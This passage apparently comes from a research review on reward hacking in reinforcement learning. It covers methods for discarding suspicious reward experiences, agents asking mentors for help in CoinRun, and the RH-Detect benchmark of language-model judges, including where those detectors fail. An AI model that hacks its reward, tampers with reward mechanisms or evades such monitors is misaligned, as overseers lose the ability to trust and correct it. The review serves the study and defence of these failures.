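One of their grid worlds involves watering tomatoes, like the one in the table, where the penalty worked well. The results may differ because the two papers used different trusted policies, and because Opryshko and colleagues compared finished policies instead of training with the penalty.

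Their own method treats surprise as a reason to examine an experience more closely. When a reward differs from what the agent's learned reward model predicts, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with the current reward model and value function, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. In one test, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell yields 5 points for a move that pushes it down. The copy that learned from the faulty cell neglected the box and scored lower, so the method rejected the experience. In a version where collecting the 5 points didn't interfere with the box, the method accepted the experience.

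Discarding every surprising reward without this comparison kept the agent from reaching the best performance. Punishing the rejected experiences worked less well than discarding them, because the punishments kept the temporary copies from learning the hack, which made the comparison less reliable. The full method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks, but training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The method needs initial data without hacks, and it can't reject a hack to which its reward model already gives a high reward, such as circling the yard.

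### Asking for help

A person can judge whether the reward is right in a new state, but the agent has to ask at the right moment. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a platform game. During training the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The agent could ask for help at any step, and when it did, a second program trained on the test levels chose the action.

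Asking when the agent was unsure of its action improved the results, but the agent mostly asked at the wall, after it had missed the coin. Deep SVDD did better, especially on the agent's internal features. This novelty detector learns to map familiar inputs close to one point and scores new ones by their distance from it. However, asking at random moments beat all the uncertainty-based methods and did about as well as Deep SVDD, probably because random questions also come early in a level.

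Trinh and colleagues then trained a program on the test levels to decide when to ask. When its input was the raw image, it asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. When its input was the agent's internal features, it asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. The features apparently didn't represent the coin, since the agent had never needed to look for it.

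*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control to an expert, in 19 environments that included video games and robot manipulation. Each method's score was the reward minus a penalty for using the expert's time, summarised over a range of penalties. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen frequency again did well. Methods based on the agent's confidence clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. In 10 environments, a program trained with access to the test conditions did much better than any method, so there is room for improvement.

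Both studies used expert programs that had mastered the test tasks and were always available. The studies measured whether the agent asked for help when it lacked skill. The reward was correct in both, so they did not test whether an agent asks for help when its reward is wrong. A robot with a wrong reward may race past a pedestrian skillfully and confidently, without asking for help.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives a more direct rule for choosing when to ask. The agent never observes its payoff and learns only from a mentor's answers. The central assumption is that the mentor's action in one state is almost as good in a similar state, with a loss of at most L times the distance between them. If L is 0.5 and the agent has asked about a state 0.3 away, reusing that answer loses at most 0.15 in payoff. An agent that asks whenever it is too far from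 every state it has asked about is using a nearest-neighbour detector, with those states as the reference set. The assumption fails for the sleeping dog if distance depends only on the robot's two features.

### Judging the behaviour instead of its novelty

Another kind of detector compares behaviour with the task instead of with past behaviour, so it can flag a familiar hack. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined examples of reward hacking and honest work from eleven public datasets. They gave six general-purpose language models 5,021 records, each with a task and a response, and asked how likely the response was to be a hack. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the best pooled AUROC, 0.962. With the alarm set at a 50% probability of a hack, it flagged 3.5% of the honest responses, while the weakest model, GPT-5 Nano, flagged 35.3%. The four stronger models with results on all the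 data were 98% to 100% accurate on responses that tampered with the reward mechanism, as the cheats in Countdown-Code do.

On the two datasets of long records in which a model uses tools over many turns, the same four models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and they missed many more hacks. Quan and colleagues note that these datasets also differ in length, format and type of hack, so the cause is unclear. Extra training on labelled examples improved a smaller model's AUROC on five of six datasets left out of training but lowered it by 0.14 on the sixth. The benchmark is static and contains no policies trained to evade these detectors, so its results don't include the effect of selection for hacks that the detectors miss.

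A judge of this kind must know what the designer wanted and have a record of what happened. For the delivery robot, that would mean a written description of the job and video of each trip. A competent judge could then notice that the robot is circling the yard with undelivered parcels, or driving at a dog. RH-Detect's judges, however, read completed responses. Judging at that stage can keep a bad example out of training, but it would not stop the robot before it reached the dog.
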